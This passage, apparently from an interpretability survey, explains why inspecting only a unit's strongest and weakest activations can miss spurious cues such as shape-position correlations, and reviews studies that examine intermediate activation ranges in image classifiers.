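Inspecting only the images that activate a unit most and least can miss a cue that shows up at intermediate activations. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) give an example in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, using a network that classifies white shapes on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

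One study ranked test images by their logit for "square". The six highest-ranked images all showed large squares and didn't reveal that the network associated squares with the left side. The researchers then drew six images at random from near the point where the logit changes sign. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and the other two showed squares elsewhere.

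This makes sense if position is a weaker cue than shape. A large, clear square gets a high logit wherever it is in the image. But when the evidence from shape is weak, position can decide the result, so a heart on the left may score about as high as an unclear square on the right. A weak cue may therefore matter mainly for images that are hard for the classifier.

The example is small and concerns an output neuron of a simple network. At this level of bias, the cue helped the network on test images where position and shape were unrelated. But O'Mahony and colleagues found the same pattern at bias levels where the cue reduced accuracy. They also retrained classifiers on CelebA and Waterbirds using images from the middle of the range, and report that this reduced reliance on spurious cues.

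The comparison of nine networks by Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that people's understanding of a unit is also weakest away from its extreme activations. They repeated the test on two networks, using photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with feature visualisations. The units' activations formed a continuous range with no separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs are unlikely to reflect a different kind of response.

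One answer is to describe a unit's whole range of activations. Earlier versions of compositional explanations used only the top 0.5%. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide the activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and search for a logical formula to describe each cluster. They found that the descriptions changed with the range, and that the networks used several ranges in their decisions. Some of the weaker activations didn't seem to be specific to any concept, so more descriptions don't always mean more information.

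Some of the methods in the surveys already avoid part of this problem. Moayeri and colleagues' spuriosity ranking sorts all the images of a class, so an inspector can look beyond the top few. Contributions, which multiply a neuron's activation by its weight, also take moderate activations into account. A neuron with activation 1 and weight 2 adds more to a class's logit than one with activation 3 and weight 0.5. Setting the first neuron to zero on a borderline image would test whether it decides the label, even if the image is not among the neuron's top-activating ones.
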